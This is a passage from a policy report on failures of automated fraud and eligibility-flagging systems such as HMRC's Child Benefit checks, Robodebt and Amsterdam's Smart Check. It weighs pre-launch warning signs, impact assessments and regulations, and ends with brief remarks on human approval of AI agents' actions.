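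HMRC chose to suspend payments first. It expected to catch some eligible people and wrote, in its assessment of the effects on different groups, that they would face a "small additional administrational burden". In the internal report from November, it defended the suspensions partly for "prompting customers to contact us". HMRC had considered the burden but guessed at its size, and the guess was far too low for a family that depended on the money.

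If an organization fixes a problem quickly once it knows, that is also some evidence against a deliberate choice. HMRC changed course within weeks, whereas Michigan's agency took 16 months from the first judge's warning and the Australian government kept Robodebt going for three years after the public outcry. Pressure from newspapers and a parliamentary committee makes HMRC's quick response weaker evidence, but the Australian government continued despite heavy public pressure too.

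By this standard, Robodebt comes closest to a choice, at least in its later years. By then officials had repeated rulings against the method, and a royal commission found that some had colluded to hide its legal problem. Rite Aid looks more like indifference, because it had sensible rules but did not enforce them. Michigan's agency is harder to classify. It turned down a consultant's advice to have a person review each decision, but the public record doesn't establish whether anyone there believed that most of the findings were wrong.

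More information would help only an organization that lacked it. An indifferent organization must be required to count its mistakes. Where officials have decided that the errors are worth accepting, counting the errors will change little unless someone outside the organization has the power to stop or penalize those officials.

### Should HMRC have given up?

Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, said HMRC "should not be discouraged" from looking for new ways to reduce fraud and error, though it had to learn from this attempt. The chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee said HMRC deserved credit for piloting an innovative idea, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*. Even the Treasury Committee's chair, who called the rollout "cavalier" (Dunton, 2025, *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud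 crackdown*), told HMRC at the January hearing that the committee had no problem with it pursuing fraud.

The case for continuing is stronger than it seems from the scandal. HMRC's alternative was to ask every family to reconfirm its eligibility periodically. If that took ten minutes each, 6.9 million families would spend 1.15 million hours on it, or about 80 hours for each eligible claimant suspended in the first rollout. A targeted check can therefore burden families less overall, even if it is often wrong, as long as wrongly matched families keep their income and only have to fill in a short form.

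HMRC's second rollout, which began in March 2026, comes much closer to that. Families now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything, and then another month before it decides. HMRC again runs the payroll check first, although the check can't clear self-employed people. The travel data now include ferries and trains, HMRC leaves out Northern Ireland families who traveled to Ireland, and the first letter is half as long. HMRC capped new enquiries at 50 a week, then raised the cap to 100 in late April, while a separate team checked the handling of every case.

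Marks reports that by July 27 HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, with almost half of those claimants found ineligible. He compares this favorably with the 39% in the first rollout. The final share could be even higher, because the cases that closed early last time mostly involved eligible people. But at 100 enquiries a week, HMRC would have opened fewer than 2,000 by July 27, so it must have sped up considerably while most outcomes were still unknown, as it did in September 2025. The risk is lower now because families keep their payments while they answer.

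Kroll and colleagues describe a practice from large internet companies that would suit a program like this. Engineers and managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount a service may fail, and delay new launches when the service exceeds it. Managers can usually override the limit, but they must explain why afterwards. HMRC could set its budget as a maximum number of eligible families who lose a payment. The auditors' recommendation that HMRC state how much risk it will accept is a step toward such a budget.

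HMRC is still under pressure to find savings. Marks expects the program to fall short of the £350 million that the government announced in 2024, and HMRC is working with the Home Office to make up part of the difference. One proposal is to search a longer period of travel records, with safeguards to exclude absences that ended before a family's claim began. HMRC also lengthened the search in 2025, but didn't realize it had done so until after it began suspending payments.

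## Which warning signs were visible before launch, and how well do they predict?

By April 2025, four months before the Child Benefit rollout began, HMRC had the figures to predict roughly how many families it would wrongly cut off. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC's forecast assumed it would find 20,475 ineligible claims in the first year, and that 61% of the claimants it suspended in the pilot were ineligible. At that rate, HMRC would have to suspend about 33,600 people to find 20,475 ineligible claims, and about 13,100 of those people would be entitled to the money. In the first rollout, HMRC suspended 14,156 eligible claimants. The prediction would have been about the right size, though the close match is partly luck, because HMRC suspended fewer people than planned and was wrong about a larger share of them.

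HMRC correctly estimated beforehand that these people would make up less than 1% of Child Benefit recipients, but 1% of 6.9 million families is 69,000.

At least one of the failures was therefore broadly foreseeable. But nobody seems to have tested whether signs like this one distinguish careless deployments from careful ones for systems that flag people.

### Nine candidate signs

The list below is this report's own interpretation of the cases, not an established test. Each sign is a fact about the deployer that someone could have known before launch.

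| Warning sign | Who could have seen it, and when | Document |
|---|---|---|
| No accuracy test on the deployer's own population | The buyer's project team, before signing | Vendor contract, test results |
| No estimate of precision | Whoever approved the spending | Business case |
| A pilot that counts successes but not false positives | Managers, when the pilot ended | Pilot evaluation |
| A risk list that names only publicity | Managers, when they decided to expand | Risk register or internal presentation |
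| Savings booked in advance | Anyone, once the budget was public | Budget papers |
| Staff cut or replaced as the system arrives | Front-line staff, months ahead | Staffing plan, meeting notes |
| No named owner | The approving board or internal auditors | Approval papers |
| Penalty before contact | Anyone who read the procedure | Staff instructions, template letter |
| No record of outcomes | The buyer, when choosing the product | Product specification, reporting plan |

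Only one of these signs was easy for outsiders to see. While the pilot was still running, the British government's autumn 2024 budget included £355 million in net savings from HMRC's Child Benefit checks. A journalist might also have obtained a template letter through a freedom of information request, but the other signs were in internal papers.

The signs also overlap. If nobody has the job of counting mistakes, a deployer will probably lack an accuracy test, an estimate of precision, a count of false positives and a record of outcomes. These four gaps may come from a single underlying problem, so they shouldn't count as four independent pieces of evidence.

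### How the five failures score

In the next table, "present" means published evidence shows or strongly implies the sign, and "unknown" means the evidence cited for that case doesn't show whether the sign was present. The marks for Rite Aid rely on the FTC's allegations.

| Warning sign | Rite Aid | MiDAS | Robodebt | Plainfield | HMRC, first rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accuracy test on own population | Present | Unknown | Present | Unknown | Absent |
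| No estimate of precision | Present | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Absent |
| Pilot counts only successes | Present | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Absent |
| Risk list names only publicity | Present | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Absent |
| Savings booked in advance | Unknown | Unknown | Present | Unknown | Present |
| Staff cut or replaced | Unknown | Present | Present | Absent | Present |
| No named owner | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Present |
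| Penalty before contact | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present |
| No record of outcomes | Present | Unknown | Unknown | Present | Absent |

The number of signs found in each case partly depends on how closely somebody investigated it. Of the 45 marks, 21 are "unknown". Rite Aid, HMRC and Robodebt have the most signs, and in each case official investigators with access to internal papers published a detailed account. MiDAS has only one confirmed sign, even though about 85% of its automatic fraud findings did not stand.

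Rite Aid and HMRC had only one warning sign in common, because they failed in different ways. Rite Aid never measured its errors, while HMRC measured them in a pilot and then made little use of the result. HMRC would have scored well on testing under a checklist based on Rite Aid alone.

The most common sign is the loss of experienced staff or of the work they did. HMRC used temporary workers. Robodebt replaced officers' enquiries to employers with a calculation. In Michigan, the agency wanted software to decide "as many parts of the claims process as possible", according to Justia's summary of a 2023 appeal ruling. But most automation is meant to save labor, so this sign is probably common among successful systems too.

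Anyone who already knows which deployments failed can keep rewording a warning sign until it fits every failure. "Penalty before contact", for example, doesn't fit MiDAS or Robodebt, because both sent people a letter or questionnaire first, although many people never saw it. "Penalty before a reply" would fit both, but it would also apply to HMRC's much more careful second rollout, which suspends payments if a family hasn't answered after a month.

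HMRC's case suggests a tenth sign: a major change to the process between the pilot and the rollout, with no new test. The cross-government board that approved the data sharing told the National Audit Office that such changes are uncommon in its experience. That makes this sign a more promising predictor than the others, because a sign that appears in every project can't show which ones will fail. The board now checks every year whether organizations have changed what they do with the shared data.

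### Two deployments with more safeguards

HMRC's second rollout has perhaps one of the nine signs. HMRC still expects the long-term savings to stay broadly unchanged, though it has not yet updated its estimates. But it has put a directorate that specializes in customer service in charge of the process, now requests two items of evidence instead of four, and has stopped questioning parents about absences that ended before their child was born. The second rollout's early results looked better than the first's, though most enquiries were still open.

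The other example is Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket cooperative. It tried live facial recognition in 25 stores from February 8 to September 7, 2024, to spot people who had previously been violent or caused other serious harm there. The country's privacy commissioner had recommended a trial and monitored it, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*.

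The supermarket trial's design avoided several of Rite Aid's mistakes. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* lists the main safeguards. Each store kept its own watchlist and did not share it, so a photograph from one city could not set off alerts in another. Staff could not add anyone under 18 or anyone they thought vulnerable. Two trained employees had to check every alert before anyone acted on it. The stores also put up signs about the cameras, whereas Rite Aid told its employees to keep theirs secret.

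Foodstuffs' facial recognition system initially sent an alert when two faces scored at least 90% for similarity. Foodstuffs raised this threshold to 92.5% after two misidentifications, according to *Facing the future* by the law firm Simpson Grierson.

The cameras made about 226 million scans, many of the same people, and produced 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of these (69%) as matches. If those confirmations were right, precision was at least that high, because some of the other 534 alerts may also have been correct.

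In Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial, staff approached the person flagged in about half of the 1,742 alerts. They had the wrong person nine times and asked two of those people to leave, according to the company's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*. That is about 1% of approaches. The company also said it had been right "over 98% of the time", citing all the alerts. But as Consumer NZ pointed out, staff never spoke to half of the people flagged, so nobody knows how many of those alerts were wrong.

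The 1% may also be too low, because some of the stores' notes were poor. Mary Sagen, in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, quotes the commissioner's full report, which found up to 13 failures of the two-person check. In another 104 cases, the notes did not show whether the match was right, whether staff approached the person, or both. Sagen treats all 117 as potential failures. If all were wrongful approaches, the error rate would be about 13%, but missing notes are weak evidence of a mistake, and staff may not have approached some of these people.

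A shopper in Rotorua took her case to New Zealand's Human Rights Review Tribunal after a store mistook her for a thief and removed her in April 2024, according to iStart's *Fighting violence with facial recognition*. She argues that facial recognition is discriminatory. Foodstuffs' trial of it could not settle that question because the company did not record the ethnicity of the people it misidentified.

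In June 2025 the commissioner found that the trial had complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act, because the safeguards reduced a high level of intrusion to an acceptable one. But the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) also warns that the software lacked training data for New Zealand's population, so nobody could be completely confident that it treated Māori and Pacific people fairly.

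The evidence of benefit is also weaker than the company's headline suggests. Scarlatti, the analytics firm Foodstuffs paid to evaluate the trial, estimated that the system cut serious harm by 16%, or about 100 incidents. The plan was to compare the trial stores with similar stores that had no cameras, but those stores gradually stopped reporting regularly. According to Sagen, Scarlatti had to rely more on changes over time. The evaluators also thought the system had probably made false approaches more likely, simply because staff approached more people.

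Foodstuffs still uses the system. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) puts the threshold at 93% and the reduction in serious harm since the trial began at 13%. Two employees must now check the quality of a photograph before adding it to a watchlist. The commissioner's report criticized Foodstuffs for not checking for poor images before the trial, and named this as one of four causes of a serious misidentification. An accuracy test with the stores' own photographs would probably have revealed the problem. So the trial had at least one of the nine signs, and it seems to have pointed to a real weakness.

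These two deployments fit the idea that fewer warning signs mean less harm. But HMRC was recovering from a scandal and a regulator was monitoring Foodstuffs throughout, so scrutiny may have produced both the safeguards and the better results. Sagen reports that Foodstuffs had run covert trials of facial recognition in 2018, so the company may have behaved quite differently without scrutiny.

### Why five failures cannot validate the list

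All five cases were included because they went wrong, so they can't show how often the same signs appear before a deployment that goes well. Suppose 10% of deployments are careless, and a sign appears in all of them and in 60% of careful ones. A deployment with the sign then has a 16% chance of being careless, not much higher than the 10% for deployments overall.

Several of the warning signs may be too common to be good predictors. Kroll and colleagues list conditions that preceded famous industrial disasters, including constant rushed work, weak internal controls and cultures in which nobody wants bad news. They add that such conditions "exist widely within the information technology sector". That is a good reason to fix them, but it also makes them less useful for identifying the next failure.

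A lack of scandal also doesn't prove that the deployer was careful. Plainfield's residents had no reason to notice the bad crime predictions, because officers ignored them. To compare deployments fairly, researchers have to check the accuracy of systems that caused no scandal too, instead of assuming they succeeded.

Hindsight makes these warning signs harder to judge. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three quarters of those judging in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those told that a flood had happened thought the city was negligent to skip the precaution. Readers of the Rite Aid complaint also know the outcome. A manager at the time did not know that investigators would later quote the single risk listed in the company's presentation, and probably saw it among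 dozens of other slides.

Even a good checklist would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 deployments are careless, and a checklist correctly classifies 80% of the careless deployments and 80% of the careful ones. It would flag 260 deployments as careless, but 180 of them would be careful.

- Careless deployments it marks: 80% of 100, which is 80.
- Careful deployments it marks: 20% of 900, which is 180.
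- Share of marked deployments that are careless: 80 out of 260, or 31%.

This is the same problem as in the shop with 100,000 visits, and the sensible response is the same. A mark should lead to a quick check, such as reviewing 100 of the system's flags, before anyone accuses the organization. Inspecting the 260 marked deployments would find 80 of the 100 careless ones. The absence of a mark is more informative, since only 20 of the 740 unmarked deployments, or 2.7%, would be careless. But I invented both the share of deployments that are careless (10%) and the share of careless deployments that are marked (80%), and the 80% is probably optimistic.

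### What predicts accidents in other fields

Workplace safety researchers have spent decades looking for leading indicators, which are measures that give warning before an accident. One of the best studied is safety climate. Researchers survey employees about whether their managers act as though safety matters, then compare the scores with injuries.

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined earlier studies and found a correlation of −0.39 between a work group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 would mean that a better climate always goes with fewer injuries.) But many such studies measure past injuries, and an accident can change how employees see their managers. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) found that an organization's climate predicted later injuries with a correlation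 of −0.24, while earlier injuries predicted the climate slightly better, at −0.29.

These correlations are useful but modest. If workplaces were split in half by climate and again by injuries, and both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation of −0.24 would put about 58% of the workplaces with a worse climate in the half with more injuries. A correlation of −0.39 would put 63% there, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. Reaching the 80% in the checklist example would take a correlation of about −0.8. A checklist that correctly classified only 63% of careless deployments and 63% of the others would raise the chance that a marked deployment is careless from 10% to 16%.

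Reports of near misses and minor accidents are harder to interpret, because a low count can mean that little goes wrong or that people keep quiet. Probst and Estrada (2010) surveyed 425 employees in industries with high injury rates and found about 2.5 unreported accidents for every reported one. Underreporting was worse where the safety climate was poor, so the most dangerous workplaces can have misleadingly good records. Similarly, HMRC's complaint total did not rise during the first rollout, which looked reassuring. Regulators should therefore be wary of treating a low number of reported errors as a sign that a deployer is careful.

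Restaurant inspections are closer to a checklist for AI deployments, since an inspector scores a business before anyone gets sick. Irwin, Ballard and colleagues (1989) compared 28 restaurants in Seattle and the surrounding county that had outbreaks of food poisoning with 56 that had not. Restaurants with poor scores at their last routine inspection were about five times as likely to have had an outbreak. But in *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (2004), Jones, Pavlin and colleagues examined 167,574 inspections in Tennessee and found no difference in average scores between restaurants with and without outbreaks. Inconsistent scoring by inspectors may be one reason. The Seattle study also found that specific violations, such as keeping food at the wrong temperature, predicted outbreaks better than the overall score. For AI deployments, a concrete fact such as "nobody has measured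 precision" might likewise predict harm better than a total score out of nine.

### A test that could settle it

Researchers could find out how well the signs predict by scoring deployments before launch and then following them.

1. Choose planned deployments at random from a public register, such as the inventory in which US federal agencies list their uses of AI, and include only systems that flag people and have not yet launched.
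2. Have two people score each deployment separately, using only documents written before launch. Lodge the scores with a third party so that nobody can change them later.
3. After a year of use, have other researchers, who have not seen the scores, check a random sample of each system's flags against independent evidence and record what happened to the people flagged.
4. Compare the scores with the results, for each sign and for the whole list.

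To test how well the warning signs predict, researchers have to measure harm, such as the share of penalized people who were innocent. If they defined a careless deployment as one without an accuracy test, the lack of a test would predict carelessness by definition. They also have to check the systems' flags themselves, because otherwise the study would leave out deployers that kept no record of outcomes.

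About 300 deployments would be enough for a first answer. If 10% of them failed, a checklist that marked 24 of the 30 failures would have an estimated detection rate of 80%, with a plausible range of 61% to 92%. If it also marked 54 of the 270 that did not fail, 31% of marked deployments would have failed, with a range of about 22% to 42%. That would be precise enough to show that marked deployments fail more often than the overall rate of 10%, but not to rank the nine signs against each other.

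The main difficulty would be getting access. Deployers with something to hide are more likely to refuse, so the researchers should record each refusal and try to learn how those systems turned out. They would also face an ethical problem if they saw an agency about to repeat Robodebt's mistake and said nothing for a year. One solution is to warn every deployer whose plans look dangerous and share the scores with a random half of the rest. That would weaken the test of prediction, because warned deployers might improve, but it would also show whether seeing a low score leads deployers to change their plans.

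A cheaper version would copy the Seattle study. Researchers would collect prelaunch documents from known failures and from similar systems that an independent check had found accurate, remove the names and outcomes, and ask people to score the documents for warning signs. This would measure how often each sign appears in good and bad deployments, but not how common bad deployments are. It would work only where the documents survive and someone can obtain them, as the royal commission did for Robodebt.

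## Do impact assessments and readiness checks catch careless deployments?

Many public bodies already have to write an impact assessment before they launch an automated system. They describe what the system is for, what data it uses, whom it could harm and how they will limit the harm. A readiness check covers the organization itself, including whether it has the staff, legal authority and money to run the system properly.

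The project team usually fills in the assessment form because it knows the system best, though it also has the most to gain from a launch. A privacy officer, lawyer or senior manager then reviews the answers, often without the power to block the launch. An assessment also depends on how well its writers foresee harm. HMRC assessed its Child Benefit checks beforehand and expected only a small burden on families.

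### A readiness check without a score

In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) propose a check for public bodies called Institutional Alignment Readiness, which they developed at the Philippine education department and the Asian Institute of Management. The check has five dimensions and assumes somebody else has tested the model. The last column of the table is this report's own application of the check to the failures described earlier.

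| Dimension | What assessors look for | What they might have found |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | Someone with authority to approve, limit or stop the project, and trained operators | HMRC had no single senior owner and used temporary staff |
| Data ecosystem maturity | Data that represent the people affected | Robodebt used yearly income to judge fortnightly benefits |
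| Human oversight capacity | Qualified reviewers who can override the system | Rite Aid rarely verified that staff had completed their training |
| Fiscal sustainability | Money to maintain the system after the pilot | Michigan's fraud penalties brought in plenty |
| Regulatory alignment readiness | A legal basis, and a way for people to contest results | Government lawyers had advised that Robodebt's averaging was unlawful |

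The assessors decide whether the organization is not yet ready or is ready for internal validation, a limited pilot or wider use. Doubts about whether it can legally share data may stop a project, while a shortage of trained operators may only confine it to a pilot. Legara and colleagues give no total score, since their evidence can't justify weights or cutoffs. A total could also hide a failure serious enough to stop the project, because one with full marks on four dimensions and zero for its legal basis would still average 80%. Without a score, though, two teams could reach different decisions from the same facts.

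The paper recommends that technical staff, compliance experts, frontline operators and an outside reviewer complete the check together before a pilot and repeat it before each expansion. Repeating it would have given HMRC a chance to question the loss of its payroll check.

Both of the paper's cases come from a large public school system. One tool estimates children's body measurements from photographs to find those who may need a referral. The team collected data and began building the model within two months, but then needed more than six months to gain access to additional schools. It later held back a faster rollout because its data came from too narrow a range of children. The other tool analyzes recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. Before it could expand, internal reviewers required limits on who could see the risk scores, a comparison with existing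 screening, and measures to avoid stigmatizing labels.

These cases are evidence that reviewers can change a project, but they can't establish that the check predicts failure. The researchers derived its five dimensions from the same two projects and state that they have not validated the check as a predictor. Both projects also stalled before wide use, whereas careless deployments go ahead. Scoring old prelaunch documents without knowing the outcomes, as suggested earlier for the warning signs, would be a better test.

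### The law in the United States

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget, or OMB, told federal agencies to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm and training for operators. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop using the systems.

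An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical work. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report these waivers, along with a yearly inventory of their AI uses.

FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies whether they had met the requirements. Some, including the Labor Department and NASA, had. Others had not finished, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

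Agencies also decide which of their systems count as high-impact. FedScoop reports that the Energy Department relabeled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as "not high-impact", which exempted them. The new label may well be correct for an office assistant, but an outsider can't tell from the inventory whether an agency changed a label to correct a mistake or to avoid work. The National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses. Across the government, agencies listed 445 of their 3,611 AI uses (about one in eight) as high-impact, according to Caputo.

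Public evidence that the deadline ended the use of a harmful system is hard to find. An agency can truthfully report that it tested a system and assessed its impact without disclosing whether it found anything wrong.

### The law in Europe and Canada

The European Union's AI Act gives duties to deployers as well as vendors. Deployers of high-risk systems, which generally include those that assess eligibility for public benefits, must monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. Public bodies and some private ones, such as lenders, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. They must notify a regulator of the result but don't need its approval. A shop with facial recognition cameras would generally not have to do this assessment.

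These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. Even on the original timetable they would have applied for only four months, so there is hardly any record of compliance.

Deman (2026) argues that the Act plays only a supporting role against algorithmic discrimination, because existing equality law still determines what counts as discrimination. Deman also finds a gap in how the Act deals with emergent bias, which develops once a system is in use.

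In Canada, a federal department must complete a scored impact assessment before it starts using an automated decision system. The department answers roughly a hundred questions about the system, its data and its safeguards, and the score puts the system in one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, and a system at the top level needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. But the score depends on the department's own answers, and good answers about safeguards can lower it.

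By the time the Canadian government revised these rules in June 2025, departments had published only a few dozen assessments. Those assessments don't show how many bad projects the questions stopped, because a department that abandons a project at the draft stage has nothing to publish.

Canada's rules also cover software that only carries out rules written by people, which the EU's definition of AI excludes. A system like MiDAS or Robodebt would therefore probably need an assessment if a Canadian federal department used it, but the AI Act probably wouldn't require one.

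### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took nearly every step an impact assessment could require, years before the AI Act's duties applied. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which new welfare applications city investigators should examine. Caseworkers had been choosing them by hand, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of faulty applications and save €2.4 million a year.

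The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, did not. City staff dropped some of the model's variables, including age, after hearing the council's concerns, but in March 2022 the council still asked them to end the experiment. It argued that the model was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council had no veto, and the city continued the experiment.

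Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It rated each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender and nationality, but other characteristics can correlate with them, so they tested the results for bias.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version. Here, a flag is wrong if the application did not deserve investigation.

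| First version of the model | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

By the first three measures, the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants, but by the last, its flags on Dutch applicants were less reliable. Both can be true because the data contained more faulty applications from non-Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalize the second measure so that needless investigations would burden each group equally.

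The city did this by changing how much each past case counted in training. Faulty applications from people with non-Western nationalities counted for less, and sound ones for more. It made the opposite change for people with Western nationalities. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

### What went wrong in the pilot

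From June to August 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than the old process had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

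The system probably produced too many flags because more than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low for real applications. In the first version's results for Dutch applicants, about 47% of applications deserved investigation and 60% of the flags were correct. If only 7% had deserved it, the same detection rate and false positive rate would have made about 11% of the flags correct. Anyone who had compared the training cases with real applications could have predicted a problem, and raising the threshold would have reduced it.

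The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men (both figures are invented). A 22% gap would mean the model wrongly flagged about 26 more women than men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in 13. The city would have needed about 4,000 applications to detect a gap of that size reliably, which would have taken seven to eight months at the pilot's pace. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, which would have been enough.

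Sources disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot. Pulitzer Center describes a person checking each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not directly compare the model's screening with theirs. A parallel check would have provided much better evidence. The city could also have continued the test that way, with caseworkers making every decision without seeing the model's scores.

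### Did the safeguards work?

One reading is that the checks worked for Smart Check. The city tested whether it was fair and better than its caseworkers, found that it was neither, and stopped after three months. Robodebt lasted for years despite much stronger evidence against it.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks the city used every tool that responsible AI recommends and still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Correcting the bias against migrants as a group could leave migrant women worse off, and further corrections could move the problem to a smaller group. The results partly support this, since reweighting by nationality widened the gap between parents and other applicants. De Zwart also objects to judging people by what others did in the past, and better test results would not answer that objection.

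But ending the pilot sent the city back to a manual process that was also biased. By the city's own analysis, caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, so Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the decision "a bit like no decision." Amsterdam promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

The first reading is stronger on the narrow question of whether a check can stop a bad system. But the pilot stopped this one, after every official reviewer had approved the plan. The Participation Council had sensibly objected 20 months earlier that fraud was rare. If the council had been able to reject the plan, the city would have saved much of the money, though it might have learned less about its caseworkers.

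Amsterdam was unusually careful. It measured its errors, gave its data to journalists and had an official who was willing to stop the project. Its case therefore doesn't show that assessments catch careless organizations.

### What can outsiders learn about a test in Britain?

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has been less open. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a member of Parliament, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and how many of those referrals had been upheld. Spencer also asked for results by protected characteristic, such as sex or race. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the requested figures.

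Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model that helps choose claims for review under Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. The department confirmed that this was a limited live test and said staff would make all the decisions.

Both statements can be true. A Targeted Case Review checks whether a claimant is paid the right amount, and can find underpayment as well as overpayment, according to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. Fraud is only one possible finding. But claimants have to answer questions and produce documents whatever the department calls the process, so the October answer gave an incomplete picture of how AI might affect them.

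The department's older model gives a better idea of what the department publishes. Since 2021 the department has used machine learning to score requests for an advance on a first Universal Credit payment, and staff review the riskiest. Its top official puts the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

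We can't calculate the model's precision from that figure without knowing how many requests it referred. If it referred 10,000, about 70% of its flags led to a rejection, but if it referred 70,000, only 10% did. The department says the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk, but this also means little unless we know what the model was compared with.

The department's July 2025 fairness analysis is more informative. It showed that the model was more likely to refer applicants from outside the UK, although staff were equally likely to reject referred applicants from either group. The model was also more likely to refer people aged 35 and over, even though those referrals were less likely to be correct. Four years after launch, the department concluded that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it. Age was the only protected characteristic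 that the department could fully measure, so the analysis doesn't establish whether the model is fair by race or sex.

The department withholds details in 17 fields of its official transparency record for the model, including how data is collected, stored and shared. It argues that publishing them could help fraudsters. That is a reasonable ground for hiding the threshold or the characteristics behind a score, but a yearly count of referrals and rejections would be of little use to a fraudster. Trendall quotes Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, as saying that departments risk "marking their own homework". Selman points out that people can challenge a refusal under freedom of information law but have no similar route when a department leaves its transparency record incomplete.

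To judge the new test, outsiders would need to know how many claims the model selected and how many of those were wrong in each direction. They would also need the same figures for a random sample of claims that staff reviewed in the same way. If 30% of the claims the model selected were wrong, compared with 28% of the random sample, the model would be barely better than random selection.

The available signs about the department are mixed. It has committed to £14.6 billion in gross savings from fraud, error and debt work by 2030–31, and booking savings in advance is one of the nine warning signs. But it is paying for up to 3,000 more counter-fraud staff, whereas some of the failed systems were introduced as experienced staff left. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* (2026) found that the department pilots new methods before expanding them but could apply good practice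 more consistently.

### When an assessment is more than paperwork

Some evidence supports the criticism that assessments become paperwork. Smart Check received its approvals before anyone knew how it would perform on live cases, and American agencies can exempt a system by changing its label. An indifferent organization can also fill in the form carelessly. Rite Aid already had sensible written rules that it did not enforce, so another document would probably have changed little unless a regulator could enforce it, as with the later FTC order.

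The evidence on the other side comes mostly from organizations already trying to be careful, such as Amsterdam and the school system. Published records may also understate how often assessments work, because projects that end early attract no attention. Nobody seems to have compared similar organizations with and without a duty to assess, so the size of the effect is unknown.

An assessment is harder to treat as paperwork if it includes an error budget, a limit on errors like those internet companies use, that is agreed before the pilot and checked by someone outside the team. If HMRC had allowed at most one in five of the families whose payments it suspended to be eligible, its pilot, at 39%, would have failed, and somebody would have had to sign a decision to go ahead anyway.

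## Do the same warning signs apply to AI agents?

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps by taking actions itself, such as editing files, sending messages or making payments. It is usually a language model connected to software tools, which the deployer lets it use on real accounts and records. MiDAS came closest to being an agent among the earlier systems because it could act on its own fraud findings, but it could only follow its logic trees. An agent works out its own steps, so the deployer doesn't know beforehand exactly what it will do.

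### From a flag to an action

A wrong flag has no effect until somebody acts on it, and human review depends on that delay. An agent's mistake can take effect within seconds. A deployer can restore the delay by requiring a person's approval for certain actions, but a busy agent may generate hundreds of requests a day, and automation bias makes people likely to approve them.

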